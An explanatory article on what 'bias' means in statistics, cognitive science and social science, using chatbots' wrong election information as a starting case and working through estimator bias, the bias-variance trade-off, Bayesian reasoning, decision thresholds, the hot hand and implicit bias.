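# What counts as bias: definitions in statistics, cognitive science and social science, and how to judge an AI system's errors

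## Error, noise and bias: the question and the statistical definition

Bias is a name for several kinds of skew in measurements, judgments and decisions. In statistics, it is the difference between the average result of a procedure and the true value. In cognitive science, it is a systematic departure of judgment from a model of correct reasoning, and in social science, it is a tendency to favour or disfavour people because of the group they belong to. Discussions of artificial intelligence use all these meanings, but people also use the word loosely for almost any mistake a system makes. This loose use causes practical problems because anyone who wants to repair a system, or hold its maker responsible, needs to know whether a mistake will recur and in which direction.

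Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes the case, summarizing reporting by the broadcaster NPR. A voter who trusted those dates could have missed the chance to register. The answer was an error, which is a difference in a single case between an output and the standard used to judge it. The standard can be a true value, as here, a model of correct reasoning, or a norm of fair treatment.

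We can't tell from the answer alone whether it was also bias, because Claude could have given the same wrong answer about Michigan in any of several situations. It might have given the right date to the next person who asked, or dates that were too early for the neighbouring district. It might have given late dates across the whole country, or only for certain states.

An error rate doesn't show whether a system is biased in the statistical sense, because it counts errors without regard to their direction. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports the results of the test behind the Michigan example, which covered seven chatbots and search tools. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time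 in three. These rates would be the same whether half the wrong dates were early and half late, or all of them were late. Another of Gardner's figures is more relevant to bias because it compares results by the language of the question. In Spanish, 32% of the voting questions met with a refusal, an error message or no answer, against 14% for the same questions in English, though this difference concerns missing answers more than wrong ones.

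*Pseudo AI Bias* (Zhai and Krajcik, 2022) lists three properties that a case of bias should have, which can serve as criteria. Deviation means the output departs from a stated standard. Systematicity means the departure recurs under stated conditions and does not average out. Tendency means the departure favors or disfavors a particular answer, thing or group. The Michigan answer meets the criterion of deviation, but does not show whether the other two are met. Statistics has the most exact account of what "average out" means and is the source of most of the vocabulary for errors.

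### A property of the procedure

Statisticians apply the word "bias" to estimators. An estimator is a rule for turning data into a guess at some unknown quantity, such as the share of a population that has a disease. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, compare the uses of the word in psychology and statistics, and they give the statistical definition as a subtraction:

bias = E(estimate) − true value

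The letter E stands for the expected value. This is the average of the estimates over all the samples that chance might have supplied, with likelier samples counting for more. Once that average is on the table, the error of any one estimate splits into two parts:

error = [estimate − E(estimate)] + [E(estimate) − true value]

The part in the first pair of brackets is noise. It varies from sample to sample and averages to zero over many repetitions. Its usual measure is the variance, the average of its square. The part in the second pair of brackets is the bias, which is the same every time. Someone who has a single estimate and knows the true value can calculate the sum of the two parts but not either part separately.

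The Michigan deadlines would fit this scheme if one scored each answer by how many days late it was. Suppose a tester asked the same question ten times and got five dates a week too early and five a week too late. All ten answers would be wrong, but the estimated bias would be zero. If all ten dates were a week too late, the estimated bias would be seven days, with no noise.

A population of just two values, 0 and 2, is small enough to list every possible sample. Its mean is 1 and each value is 1 away from the mean, so its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1. A statistician who does not know this draws two values, putting the first back before drawing the second, and uses them to estimate the variance. The statistician takes the mean of the two drawn values, squares each value's distance from that mean, adds the squares and divides. The dispute is over the divisor.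 The obvious choice is n, the number of values drawn (here 2), but most textbooks recommend n − 1 (here 1).

| Values drawn | Sum of squared distances | Estimate, dividing by n | Estimate, dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The four samples are equally likely. Dividing by n gives 0.5 on average, while the true value is 1, so this rule has a bias of −0.5, but it gives exactly the right answer half the time. Dividing by n − 1 gives 1 on average, so it is unbiased, but each of its four estimates is off by a full unit. Bias describes how a procedure performs across all the samples it could meet, so whether a procedure is biased does not determine whether a particular output is correct.

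Nobody in the example was careless or partial. The bias of −0.5 arose because the statistician did not know the population mean and used the mean of the two drawn values instead. Drawn values tend to lie closer to their own mean than to the population mean, so this method underestimates the variance on average. Had the statistician known that the true mean was 1 and used it, dividing by n would have given 1 for each of the four samples. In general, dividing by n when using the sample mean gives on average (n − 1)/n of the true variance. That is half for two values, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred, so the bias shrinks as samples grow. Dividing by n − 1 instead removes the bias. Statisticians call this Bessel's correction, after Friedrich Bessel.

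Bias also depends on the quantity being estimated. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and in this population it is also 1. The square roots of the four unbiased variance estimates are 0, 1.41, 1.41 and 0, which average about 0.71. The estimates are unbiased for the variance, but their square roots are, on average, well below the standard deviation. Anyone who calls a procedure biased should name the quantity it is meant to estimate and say which repetitions are being averaged: the same question asked again, other questions of the same type, or the same question put to other systems.

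Many AI outputs are not numbers, so their error cannot be calculated by subtracting the true value. For example, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a guide from OpenAI's ChatGPT that listed a US Senate race in Missouri when no such seat was on the ballot. Although we cannot measure how far an invented race is from the truth, we can measure how often a chatbot invents a race and whether it keeps inventing the same one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) similarly applies the statistical distinction between bias and variance to language models, counting a steady preference for one particular wrong answer as bias and inconsistent choices as variance.

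### How a biased procedure can be more accurate

In the example with 0 and 2, most people would rather have the rule that is right half the time than the rule that is always off by one. Statisticians have a measure that agrees with them. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, and it obeys a simple identity:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The proof starts from the fact that the error is the sum of the noise and the bias. Its square is therefore the squared noise, plus the squared bias, plus twice the product of the two. Averaging over all samples turns the squared noise into the variance and leaves the squared bias unchanged, because the bias is constant. The product averages to zero, because the noise averages to zero and multiplying it by a constant bias still gives zero.

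Dividing by n gives errors of −1, 0, 0 and −1 in the four samples. Their mean square is 0.5, of which 0.25 is squared bias and 0.25 is variance. Dividing by n − 1 removes the bias but doubles the mean squared error. The errors are then −1, 1, 1 and −1, and their mean square is 1, all of which is variance.

That population is artificial, but the same thing happens in ordinary work. Hahn and Harris describe a researcher who wants to estimate what proportion of a population will contract a disease. If x of the 10 people examined have it, the natural estimate is x/10, which is unbiased. A Bayesian researcher would start from a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible proportion is before any data come in, and then revise it using the sample. If the prior treats all proportions from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the average of the revised distribution is (x + 1)/12. This is the same as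 adding two imaginary people to the sample, one with the disease and one without.

Those two imaginary people pull the estimate towards one half. If the true proportion is p, the bias is (1 − 2p)/12, so on average the rule overestimates proportions below one half and underestimates those above it. It is unbiased only when p is one half. The imaginary people also make the estimate vary less from sample to sample, because each real person now counts for a twelfth of the total instead of a tenth. Whether this reduction in noise is worth the added bias depends on p.

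| True proportion | Rule | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | x/10 | 0 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 0.3 | (x + 1)/12 | 0.0011 | 0.0146 | 0.0157 |
| 0.05 | x/10 | 0 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
| 0.05 | (x + 1)/12 | 0.0056 | 0.0033 | 0.0089 |

At a true proportion of 0.3, the biased rule cuts the mean squared error by a quarter. At 0.05 it nearly doubles the error, because the pull towards one half is now strong and the natural estimate has little variance to reduce. The biased rule has the lower error for proportions between about 0.14 and 0.86. Hahn and Harris report the same pattern for samples of 5, 10 and 20, with the biased rule doing better over most of the range and on average. That average gives every possible proportion the same weight, but someone who studies rare diseases works with proportions near zero, where the biased rule does worse.

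Requiring zero bias can even lead to absurd estimates. Suppose calls reach a switchboard at random, at a steady but unknown average rate. An operator counts the calls in one minute and wants to estimate the probability that none will come in the next two. The only unbiased rule is to estimate 1 when the count is even and −1 when it is odd. After a minute with 100 calls, the operator would estimate that the next two minutes are certain to pass without a call. After a minute with 101, the estimate would be −1, which is impossible for a probability. The rule is still unbiased because unbiasedness only requires the errors to average out to zero over many minutes.

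How much bias matters depends on what people do with the estimates. Averaging k independent estimates divides the variance by k but leaves the bias unchanged. For the earlier population of 0 and 2, the rule that divides by n then has a mean squared error of 0.25 + 0.25/k, and the unbiased rule has 1/k. With three estimates, the two rules have equal error. With a hundred, the biased rule's error is still about 0.25, while the unbiased rule's has fallen to 0.01. A patient who will receive one estimate has good reason to care about total error and very little reason to ask how much of it is bias. A health ministry that adds up a hundred thousand such estimates should care most about the bias, because it remains in the sum after the noise has mostly cancelled out.

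### Biased samples and instruments

Both worked examples assume that everyone had the same chance of entering the sample and that the recorded values were correct. Much of the bias that worries researchers enters the data before they apply any formula.

Sampling bias arises when some members of a population are more likely than others to end up in the sample. Suppose a company tests a cold remedy only on men, and the remedy helps 60% of men and 40% of women. In a population with equal numbers of each, it helps 50%, but the trial's estimate will center on 60%, ten points too high. Recruiting more men reduces the noise but not the bias. The typical noise is about five points with 100 men and about half a point with 10,000, so in the larger trial the wrong figure only looks more certain. The estimate is biased for people in general, but not for men.

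Real samples can be biased in less obvious ways. People who volunteer for studies tend to come from families of higher socioeconomic status. People who drop out of a study may differ from those who stay. If doctors look harder for diabetes in obese patients than in others, they will find more of it in those patients, and a researcher who relies on their records will overstate the link between obesity and diabetes.

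Measurement bias comes from the instrument. If a scale always reads a kilogram heavy, the average of a thousand readings will also be a kilogram too high. Questionnaires are instruments too. Most patients asked how many cigarettes they smoked last week will get the number wrong. If their guesses scatter evenly around the truth, the errors are noise, and a larger survey will reduce their effect on the average. But a larger survey won't correct the bias that results when nearly everyone guesses low.

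The 13.9% in Gardner's test is also an estimate, and it can be questioned in the same way. The researchers took their prompts from Google's most common autocomplete searches and asked about 63 races that election forecasters had rated as close. If chatbots do better on races with more press coverage, and close races get a lot of it, the figure is too low as an estimate for the whole country. If close races also attract more misleading material, it may be too high. Schaul and Duncan's test for *The Washington Post* used a much broader sample, with addresses in every US county, but it asked for complete voter guides, a different and probably harder task. The results of one test therefore can't be used to check the results of the other.

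Schaul and Duncan also traced many of the errors they found to websites with false information, which the chatbots had often cited. Those sites appeared to be partly AI-generated. A bad source is much like the scale that reads heavy, because every chatbot that relies on it will repeat its mistake. A voter who checks with a second chatbot may therefore get the same wrong answer.

Medical researchers use the word "bias" more broadly than the statistical definition does. The US National Library of Medicine indexes papers with a fixed vocabulary, the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), whose *Bias* entry covers "any deviation of results or inferences from the truth" and the processes that lead to it. This includes systematic measurement error, flaws in study design, and the ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures about groups. In that case the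 figures may be accurate and only the reasoning wrong. Taken literally, "any deviation" would also include noise, which the statistical definition separates from bias.

The library adds that there is "no sense of prejudice or subjectivity implied". The medical and statistical definitions agree on this, and it is where technical and everyday usage most often conflict. A hospital statistician who calls a diagnostic model biased may mean only that its risk scores are two points too high for every patient. If a journalist repeats the remark, many readers will think the model treats some patients worse than others, which may also be true but is not what the statistician said.

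### Two senses from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use the word in two further ways, and neither of them refers to an error.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that allows a learning program to go beyond its examples. In their survey, Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition of it as any basis for choosing one generalization over another "other than strict consistency with the ...". Suppose a mail filter uses three yes-or-no features: whether a message contains a link, whether it has an attachment, and whether the sender is unknown. These give eight possible combinations, and the filter has correctly labeled examples for five of them. Each of the remaining three could be wanted or unwanted mail, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete rules fit the examples perfectly. For any of the three missing combinations, four of the rules give "wanted" and four give "unwanted",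 so the examples alone offer no reason to prefer either answer. To do better than chance, the filter needs some other basis for choosing among the rules, such as a preference for those that use as few features as possible.

A preference of this sort can produce statistical bias when the true rule is more complicated than the rules the program favours. It also tends to lower the variance, because the result depends less on which examples the program happened to receive. Hahn and Harris illustrate this trade-off with a 1992 experiment in which Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat trained neural networks of different sizes on 200 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 600 others. The smallest networks, which could represent only a narrow range of rules, had high bias and low variance, while the largest had low bias and high variance. A learner with nothing but bias would ignore its data,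 though one with too little would fit every accident of its sample. Hahn and Harris point out that the trade-off varies with the problem and the measure of success, so the experiment does not establish the best network size in general. The same idea applies to the estimate (x + 1)/12, whose two imaginary people are an assumption that did not come from the data. They make the estimate better or worse depending on how well that assumption suits the disease.

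The remaining sense of "bias" is used in neural network engineering. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a bias term that does not depend on the inputs, and passes the total through a simple function. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1 and each with a weight of 1, and switches on when its total is above zero. With a bias term of −1.5 it switches on only if both inputs are 1, while with −0.5 one is enough. Changing the bias term moves the boundary between on and off, and training adjusts it along with the weights.

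Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, trace this usage to ADALINE, a single-layer network that Bernard Widrow developed in 1960. Earlier artificial neurons used a fixed threshold to much the same effect, but it was not called a bias. Lindloff and Siegert warn against confusing the bias term with statistical bias or with the social concerns behind calls for less biased AI. The confusion is a real risk because a trained network's file may contain thousands of numbers labelled "bias". These are bias terms, and their presence is no evidence of how far the network's outputs stray from the truth or whom the errors affect.

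## How cognitive science defines bias

Cognitive scientists often study judgments that they can't compare with a known true value. If a doctor gives a patient a 30% chance of relapse and the patient relapses, the figure may still have been right, since three in ten such patients should relapse. Researchers can still check whether the doctor reasoned correctly from the evidence to the 30%. They therefore measure cognitive bias against a model of correct reasoning, whereas statisticians measure bias against the true value. For judgments of probability, the usual model is Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

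### Bookbags and poker chips

In the 1960s psychologists compared people with Bayes' rule by using bags of colored chips. One bag might hold 60% red chips and 40% blue, and the other 40% red and 60% blue. The participants saw chips drawn from one of the bags and said how likely it was to be the mostly red one. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer most simply in the form of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(e|H1)/P(e|H2)

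H1 and H2 are the two hypotheses, here the mostly red bag and the mostly blue one, and e is the evidence. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H1 is true than if H2 is. A red chip has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a blue chip cancels a red one. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1 and the experimenter draws eight red chips and four blue, putting each back before the next draw. The four surplus red chips raise the odds to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 5 to 1, which is an 84% probability that the bag is the mostly red one.

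People moved in the right direction but not far enough, so they might have said 70%. Researchers called this conservatism. Hahn and Harris review several explanations, none of which covers all the data. Participants may have thought that the two bags produced more similar samples than they did, and training them to estimate the samples better reduced the conservatism. They may also have judged single chips well but combined many chips badly. Another possible source is random error, which can look like a bias when the scale has an end. If the right answer is 97%, random error can lower a participant's answer by many points but raise it by three at most, so the answers will average too low even if nobody is cautious.

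The psychologists who ran these experiments had a fairly favorable view of human reasoning. In a 1967 review, Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach judged that probability theory came reasonably close to describing how people draw inferences.

### Heuristics and biases

In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge probabilities by heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but aren't guaranteed to. One is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ease of recall also depends on factors other than frequency, such as press coverage, so the rule tends to fail in predictable cases.

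The bookbag researchers had measured how far people were from the right answer, whereas Tversky and Kahneman looked for answers that broke a rule of probability. In their best-known problem, people read about a woman called Linda who cares about discrimination and social justice, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second option. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more likely. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Identifying it requires no facts about Linda, who is fictional, because the standard is a rule of reasoning.

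They also found base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something was before the evidence came in. Suppose a disease affects 10% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The odds of disease start at 1 to 9. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. Someone who ignored the base rate entirely would say 90%.

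### Gigerenzer's objection

The disease example comes from Gigerenzer's *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018). He uses it to argue that the heuristics-and-biases program made people look more irrational than they are. The "bias bias" is researchers' tendency to see systematic bias where there is only unsystematic error or no verifiable error.

Part of the objection concerns how researchers word their questions. The same facts are much easier to use when they are given as counts of people. Of every 100 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, while 9 of the 90 healthy people also test positive, so half of the 18 positive results are correct. In one study, 21% of 160 gynecologists could work out the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram when they were given the information as conditional probabilities. After training to convert those into counts, 87% could.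 A two-hour course raised college students' correct answers from 10% to 90%, and they did just as well three months later.

These results are strong evidence against the popular comparison of cognitive biases with optical illusions, which persist even after the viewer understands them. They are weaker evidence that the bias never existed, since a gynecologist who has not had the training and reads about a test in percentages will probably still misjudge it. People do depart from Bayes' rule under those conditions, but the conditions are narrower than a phrase like "people neglect base rates" suggests.

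Gigerenzer also objects that researchers often use the wrong standard. A valid rule of statistics or logic is not always the right one for a given task. Hahn and Harris discuss a case that fits this complaint. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the underlying rule by proposing other sets of three. Some guessed a rule such as "numbers rising by two" and proposed only sets that fitted it, such as 10, 12, 14. The experimenter answered yes each time, because the real rule was "rising numbers". Wason judged these participants by Karl Popper's principle that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses, and their tendency became famous as confirmation bias.

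But their strategy could not expose the mistake because the real rule was broader than their guess. If the rule had been "even numbers rising by two", someone with the same guess could have proposed 1, 3, 5 and learned that the guess was wrong. In many realistic problems, testing cases that fit one's guess is the more effective strategy, so preferring such tests is not in itself a departure from correct reasoning.

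A shortcut can even break a rule of probability without making a person's beliefs less accurate overall. A leading explanation of the conjunction fallacy is that people average probabilities when they should multiply them. Suppose someone gives Linda a 10% chance of being a bank teller and a 90% chance of being a feminist. Averaging gives a 50% chance that she is both, which is illogical because it exceeds the 10% for bank teller alone. If the two are unrelated, the correct answer is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. But in ordinary life people know such probabilities only roughly, and multiplying compounds their errors. If two estimates are each twice what they should be, their product is four times what it should be, while their average is only twice. In computer simulations, Peter Juslin and colleagues found that averaging can do about as well as multiplying when the estimates are this uncertain.

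### What it takes to show a costly bias

Hahn and Harris conclude that researchers need more than examples of people making mistakes to show that a way of judging is biased and harmful. Researchers must show that it is wrong on average, that it is wrong across a broad range of cases, and that the errors do harm, if only by reducing accuracy.

Many well-known experiments on bias do not show how a habit of thought affects accuracy on average. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two reports, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Participants found the report they agreed with more convincing, and the mixed evidence left them more certain of their original views. Two reports designed by the experimenters cannot show how this apparent partiality affects accuracy over the many studies a person meets in life.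 Some surprising studies are flawed, so a reader who examines them harder may end up with more accurate beliefs than one who trusts every study equally.

Testing a broad range of cases matters because an error can change direction across the range. Someone who ignores base rates will put the chance of disease at 90% after the positive test described above, when the right answer is 50%. In a specialist clinic where 90% of patients have the disease, the right answer after the same result is about 99%, but that person will still say 90%. A researcher who studied only the general population would conclude that people jump to conclusions, while one who studied only the clinic would conclude that they are too cautious.

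Research on optimism ran into this problem. Psychologists had found that people think themselves less likely than others to suffer various misfortunes, and they called this an optimistic bias. Most people can't all be safer than average, so the finding seemed to show wishful thinking. Later studies varied how common the events were and whether they were good or bad, with these results:

| | Rare event | Common event |
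|---|---|---|
| Bad event | "Less likely to happen to me": optimism | "More likely to happen to me": pessimism |
| Good event | "Less likely to happen to me": pessimism | "More likely to happen to me": optimism |

Wishful thinking can't explain the pessimism. A simpler explanation is that people who compare themselves with others think mostly about themselves. When asked whether they are more likely than average to have a house fire, they think about how unlikely a fire is and answer "less likely", forgetting that it is just as unlikely for everyone else. The same reasoning makes them too pessimistic about winning a prize, which is rare, and about catching a cold, which is common. There may well be a systematic error, but it leans towards "less likely" for rare events and "more likely" for common ones, whether or not people want them to happen.

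Some researchers still call the pattern an optimism bias and treat the rarity of the event as a condition that strengthens or reverses it. Hahn and Harris object that such conditions need a theoretical reason. Otherwise, anyone can defend any supposed bias by listing the circumstances in which it failed to appear.

Conservatism turned out to have the same weakness, although Hahn and Harris credit the bookbag research with coming closest to meeting their requirements. None of the more than 500 experimental conditions listed in the appendix to Benjamin's review, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2018), used evidence weaker than a chip from a 60/40 bag. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested 500 people on 16 strengths of evidence, including much weaker ones. Participants again made too little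 of strong evidence, but they made too much of weak evidence. The switch came at evidence that should raise a probability from 50% to about 64%, so half a century of experiments had mainly covered the range where people are too cautious. According to the curve fitted to the participants' answers, people treat a clue that should raise a probability from 50% to 51% as if it raised it to about 52%, and one that should raise it to 90% as if it raised it to about 83%.

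Evidence that cognitive biases harm people is harder to find. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could in theory keep paying a little for each swap forever. Gigerenzer cites a 2016 review by Hal Arkes and colleagues, who searched more than 100 studies of such circular preferences and found none showing that anyone could exploit a person in this way. He grants that a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence that there is none. Laboratory tasks are also poorly suited to detecting harm, because the options often differ so little in value that choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing. The definition of a cognitive bias does not require harm, so a harmless departure from Bayes' rule still counts, though there may be little reason to correct it.

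### Response bias and the best threshold

People often have to act on a probability. A radiologist who is unsure about a mammogram, for example, must still decide whether to refer the patient for more tests. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates how the choice of threshold affects such decisions. A radiologist who refers every woman with at least a 5% chance of cancer might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly refer 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might find 95 of the cancers but wrongly refer 50 of the healthy women. The lower threshold makes the radiologist more willing to refer patients, but no better or worse at telling women with cancer from healthy women.

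Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals and psychologists later adopted, measures these two things separately. In this theory, a response bias is a readiness to give one answer over the other. An unbiased decision-maker in this sense always picks the hypothesis that makes the evidence more probable, and so says yes whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1. This is often a bad policy because it ignores how common the condition is and how much each kind of mistake matters.

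The best threshold follows from comparing the two answers. Let H1 be the hypothesis that the disease is present and H2 that it is absent. Saying yes produces either a hit, with a benefit, or a false alarm, with a cost. Saying no produces either a correct rejection, with a benefit, or a miss, with a cost. Their average values, given the evidence e, are:

value of yes = P(H1|e) × benefit of hit − P(H2|e) × cost of false alarm

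value of no = P(H2|e) × benefit of correct rejection − P(H1|e) × cost of miss

Yes is the better answer when its value is higher. Collecting the terms for H1 on one side and those for H2 on the other gives:

P(H1|e) × (benefit of hit + cost of miss) > P(H2|e) × (benefit of correct rejection + cost of false alarm)

By Bayes' rule, P(H1|e)/P(H2|e) equals the likelihood ratio times P(H1)/P(H2). Substituting this and rearranging leaves the likelihood ratio alone on the left:

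P(e|H1)/P(e|H2) > [P(H2)/P(H1)] × [(benefit of correct rejection + cost of false alarm)/(benefit of hit + cost of miss)]

The right-hand side is the best threshold. Swets and colleagues give the same formula and credit it to work from 1954. Hahn and Harris invert the base-rate ratio, printing it as P(H1)/P(H2). This must be a slip, because it would make a doctor diagnose a disease more readily the rarer it was. For example, if a condition is present in one case in three and all costs and benefits are equal, the threshold should be 2, because the evidence has to outweigh starting odds of 2 to 1 against.

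Suppose a disease has a prevalence of 1%, a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the benefits are zero. The threshold is then (0.99/0.01) × (1/50), or 1.98. Because the disease is rare, the threshold would be 99 if the two errors were equally bad. A patient exactly at the 1.98 threshold has about a 2% chance of being ill.

For example, a scan might have three results. Among ill patients, 75% of scans look suspicious, 15% doubtful and 10% clear. Among healthy patients, the figures are 5%, 10% and 85%. A suspicious scan therefore has a likelihood ratio of 15, and a doubtful one has a ratio of 1.5. The table shows the outcomes for 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, with each false alarm counted as one unit of loss.

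| Threshold | Scans treated as positive | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unbiased) | Suspicious and doubtful | 10 | 1,485 | 1,495 | 1,985 |
| 1.98 (best) | Suspicious | 25 | 495 | 520 | 1,745 |
| 99 (costs ignored) | None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |

The unbiased threshold leads to a greater loss than the biased threshold of 1.98. The threshold of 99 produces by far the fewest errors, but does so by classifying all 100 ill patients as healthy.

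A response bias is therefore a cognitive bias only if the person's threshold differs systematically from the best one. To show that it does, researchers need to know what the person believed about the base rates and what each outcome was worth to them, and Hahn and Harris note that experimenters rarely measure either. The psychologists of the 1960s found conservatism in how people adjust their thresholds too. People shifted them in the right direction but not far enough.

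### The hot hand: a bias in the researchers' measure

Researchers can also miscalculate the standard. Many basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this with 26 college players, most of whom took 100 shots each. On average the players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was small enough to be chance, so the researchers concluded that the hot hand was a cognitive illusion. Most researchers agreed for three decades, and the case became a common example of how people see patterns in random events.

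Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a flaw in the measure, which they illustrate with a fair coin. Someone flips it three times, writes down the result of every flip that comes straight after heads, and works out the proportion of heads among the results written down. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Results written down | Proportion of heads |
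|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |
| Average of the six proportions | | 5/12 |

The average is 5/12, or about 42%, although most people expect 1/2. Each flip is independent, and four of the eight recorded results are heads. The average is below 1/2 because it gives each sequence equal weight, even though HHT and HHH supply two results each and the others only one. The 1985 researchers did much the same when they calculated a percentage for each player and then averaged across players.

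*Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic of streak length one* (2024) derives a general formula for the average proportion after a single success, where p is the chance of success and n the number of trials:

p/[1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)] − (1 − p)/(n − 1)

With p = 1/2 and n = 3, this is 2/3 − 1/4, which is 5/12 again. With 100 flips it is 49.5%, so the flaw almost disappears for streaks of one, but it remains large for streaks of three. Miller and Sanjurjo calculate that a player with a constant 50% chance of making each of 100 shots should appear to do about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. In statistical terms, the 1985 measure was a biased estimator, and the researchers should have compared its results with about −8 instead of zero.

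Without a hot hand, the measure should show players doing worse after hits, so players who do even slightly better are evidence for one. Correcting the measure for each player's own record raises the average gap in the 1985 data from 3 percentage points to 13. Miller and Sanjurjo also compared each player's shots with random reorderings of the same hits and misses, which avoids the flaw, and got similar results.

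Researchers still dispute how far this vindicates the fans. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, reanalyzed the 1985 data and found that the evidence against randomness came from one of the 26 players, who made 16 shots in a row after missing 15 of the previous 18. They also calculated that the existing experiments were too small to detect streakiness of a plausible size. Miller and Sanjurjo (2024), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, have since analyzed four controlled shooting experiments. In a working-paper version, they report strong evidence of hot-hand shooting in all the data they gathered.

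Even if the hot hand is real, people may overestimate it, which would still be a cognitive bias. There is some evidence that players can judge which teammates shoot better after a streak. In one experiment, semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much their shooting improved after three hits, without having watched the shots, and the rankings correlated at 0.6 with the actual improvements. But a ranking doesn't show whether the players overestimate the size of the effect. Testing that would require measuring the streakiness people expect on the same scale as the streakiness in the shots, and Ritzwoller and Romano found no study that did so.

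## How the social sciences define bias

Social bias concerns the treatment of people from different groups, whereas cognitive bias can concern anything people reason about, including basketball shots and chips in a bag. Psychologists, economists and test designers each define social bias more exactly, and their definitions differ on whether a biased person has to be wrong about anything.

### Favoritism, prejudice and implicit bias

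Social psychologists define intergroup bias, or in-group favoritism, as a systematic tendency to evaluate one's own group or its members more favorably than another group. The European Center for Populism Studies' *Intergroup Bias* gives this definition and draws on the psychologists Miles Hewstone, Mark Rubin and Hazel Willis, who say the bias can involve behavior (discrimination), attitudes (prejudice) and thoughts (stereotyping).

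Researchers can detect in-group bias without knowing how good either group is. Suppose two departments score both departments' proposals, and each rates its own a point higher than the other's. The two sets of scores can't both be accurate, though one may be. In other cases accuracy doesn't apply, as when people prefer to have lunch with members of their own group.

Prejudice is a narrower idea. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014) find that scholarly usage fits the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, "dislike, hostility, or unjust behaviour deriving from preconceived and unfounded opinions". Prejudice in this sense involves an error, because people have no good reason to hold an unfounded opinion. It also involves hostility or injustice, which favoritism does not require. A manager who spends an extra hour preparing candidates from her own group for their interviews may have nothing against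 the other candidates and believe nothing false about them, but she still lowers their chances.

People may also treat groups differently without meaning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* describes a man who believes in equality but might still distrust feedback from female co-workers or hire men over equally qualified women. Psychologists have often attributed such behavior to a hidden attitude or association in memory, which they try to measure with timed tasks. In the best known of these, the Implicit Association Test, people sort faces and words by pressing one of two keys. If they respond faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when black faces do, the researcher infers that they associate white people more strongly with pleasant things.

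De Houwer objects in *Implicit Bias is Behavior* that nobody can observe the hidden attitude. When test scores fail to predict how people treat others, researchers can't easily tell whether the test measured the attitude badly or their theory of how it affects behavior is wrong. De Houwer therefore defines implicit bias as behavior that is automatically influenced by cues to other people's social group. The influence may be quick, unintentional, unconscious or hard to control. By this definition, a difference in response times on the test is itself an instance of implicit bias. It may help predict how someone hires, much as performance in a driving simulator helps predict performance on the road, if the conditions are similar enough.

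Under De Houwer's definition, the influence must be systematic but need not violate any norm. Someone who automatically speaks more slowly on hearing a foreign accent would show implicit bias even if the listener was grateful. By contrast, Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, count an unconscious preference for articles by men over similar articles by women as bias because it violates the ideal of treating men and women equally, but they do not count an unconscious preference for apples over pears. De Houwer's definition is easier to test because an experimenter can vary the faces on a screen and time the responses without settling a moral question. But because the definition doesn't require a norm violation, a positive result is weaker evidence that anyone was wronged.

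### Taste, group averages and mistaken beliefs

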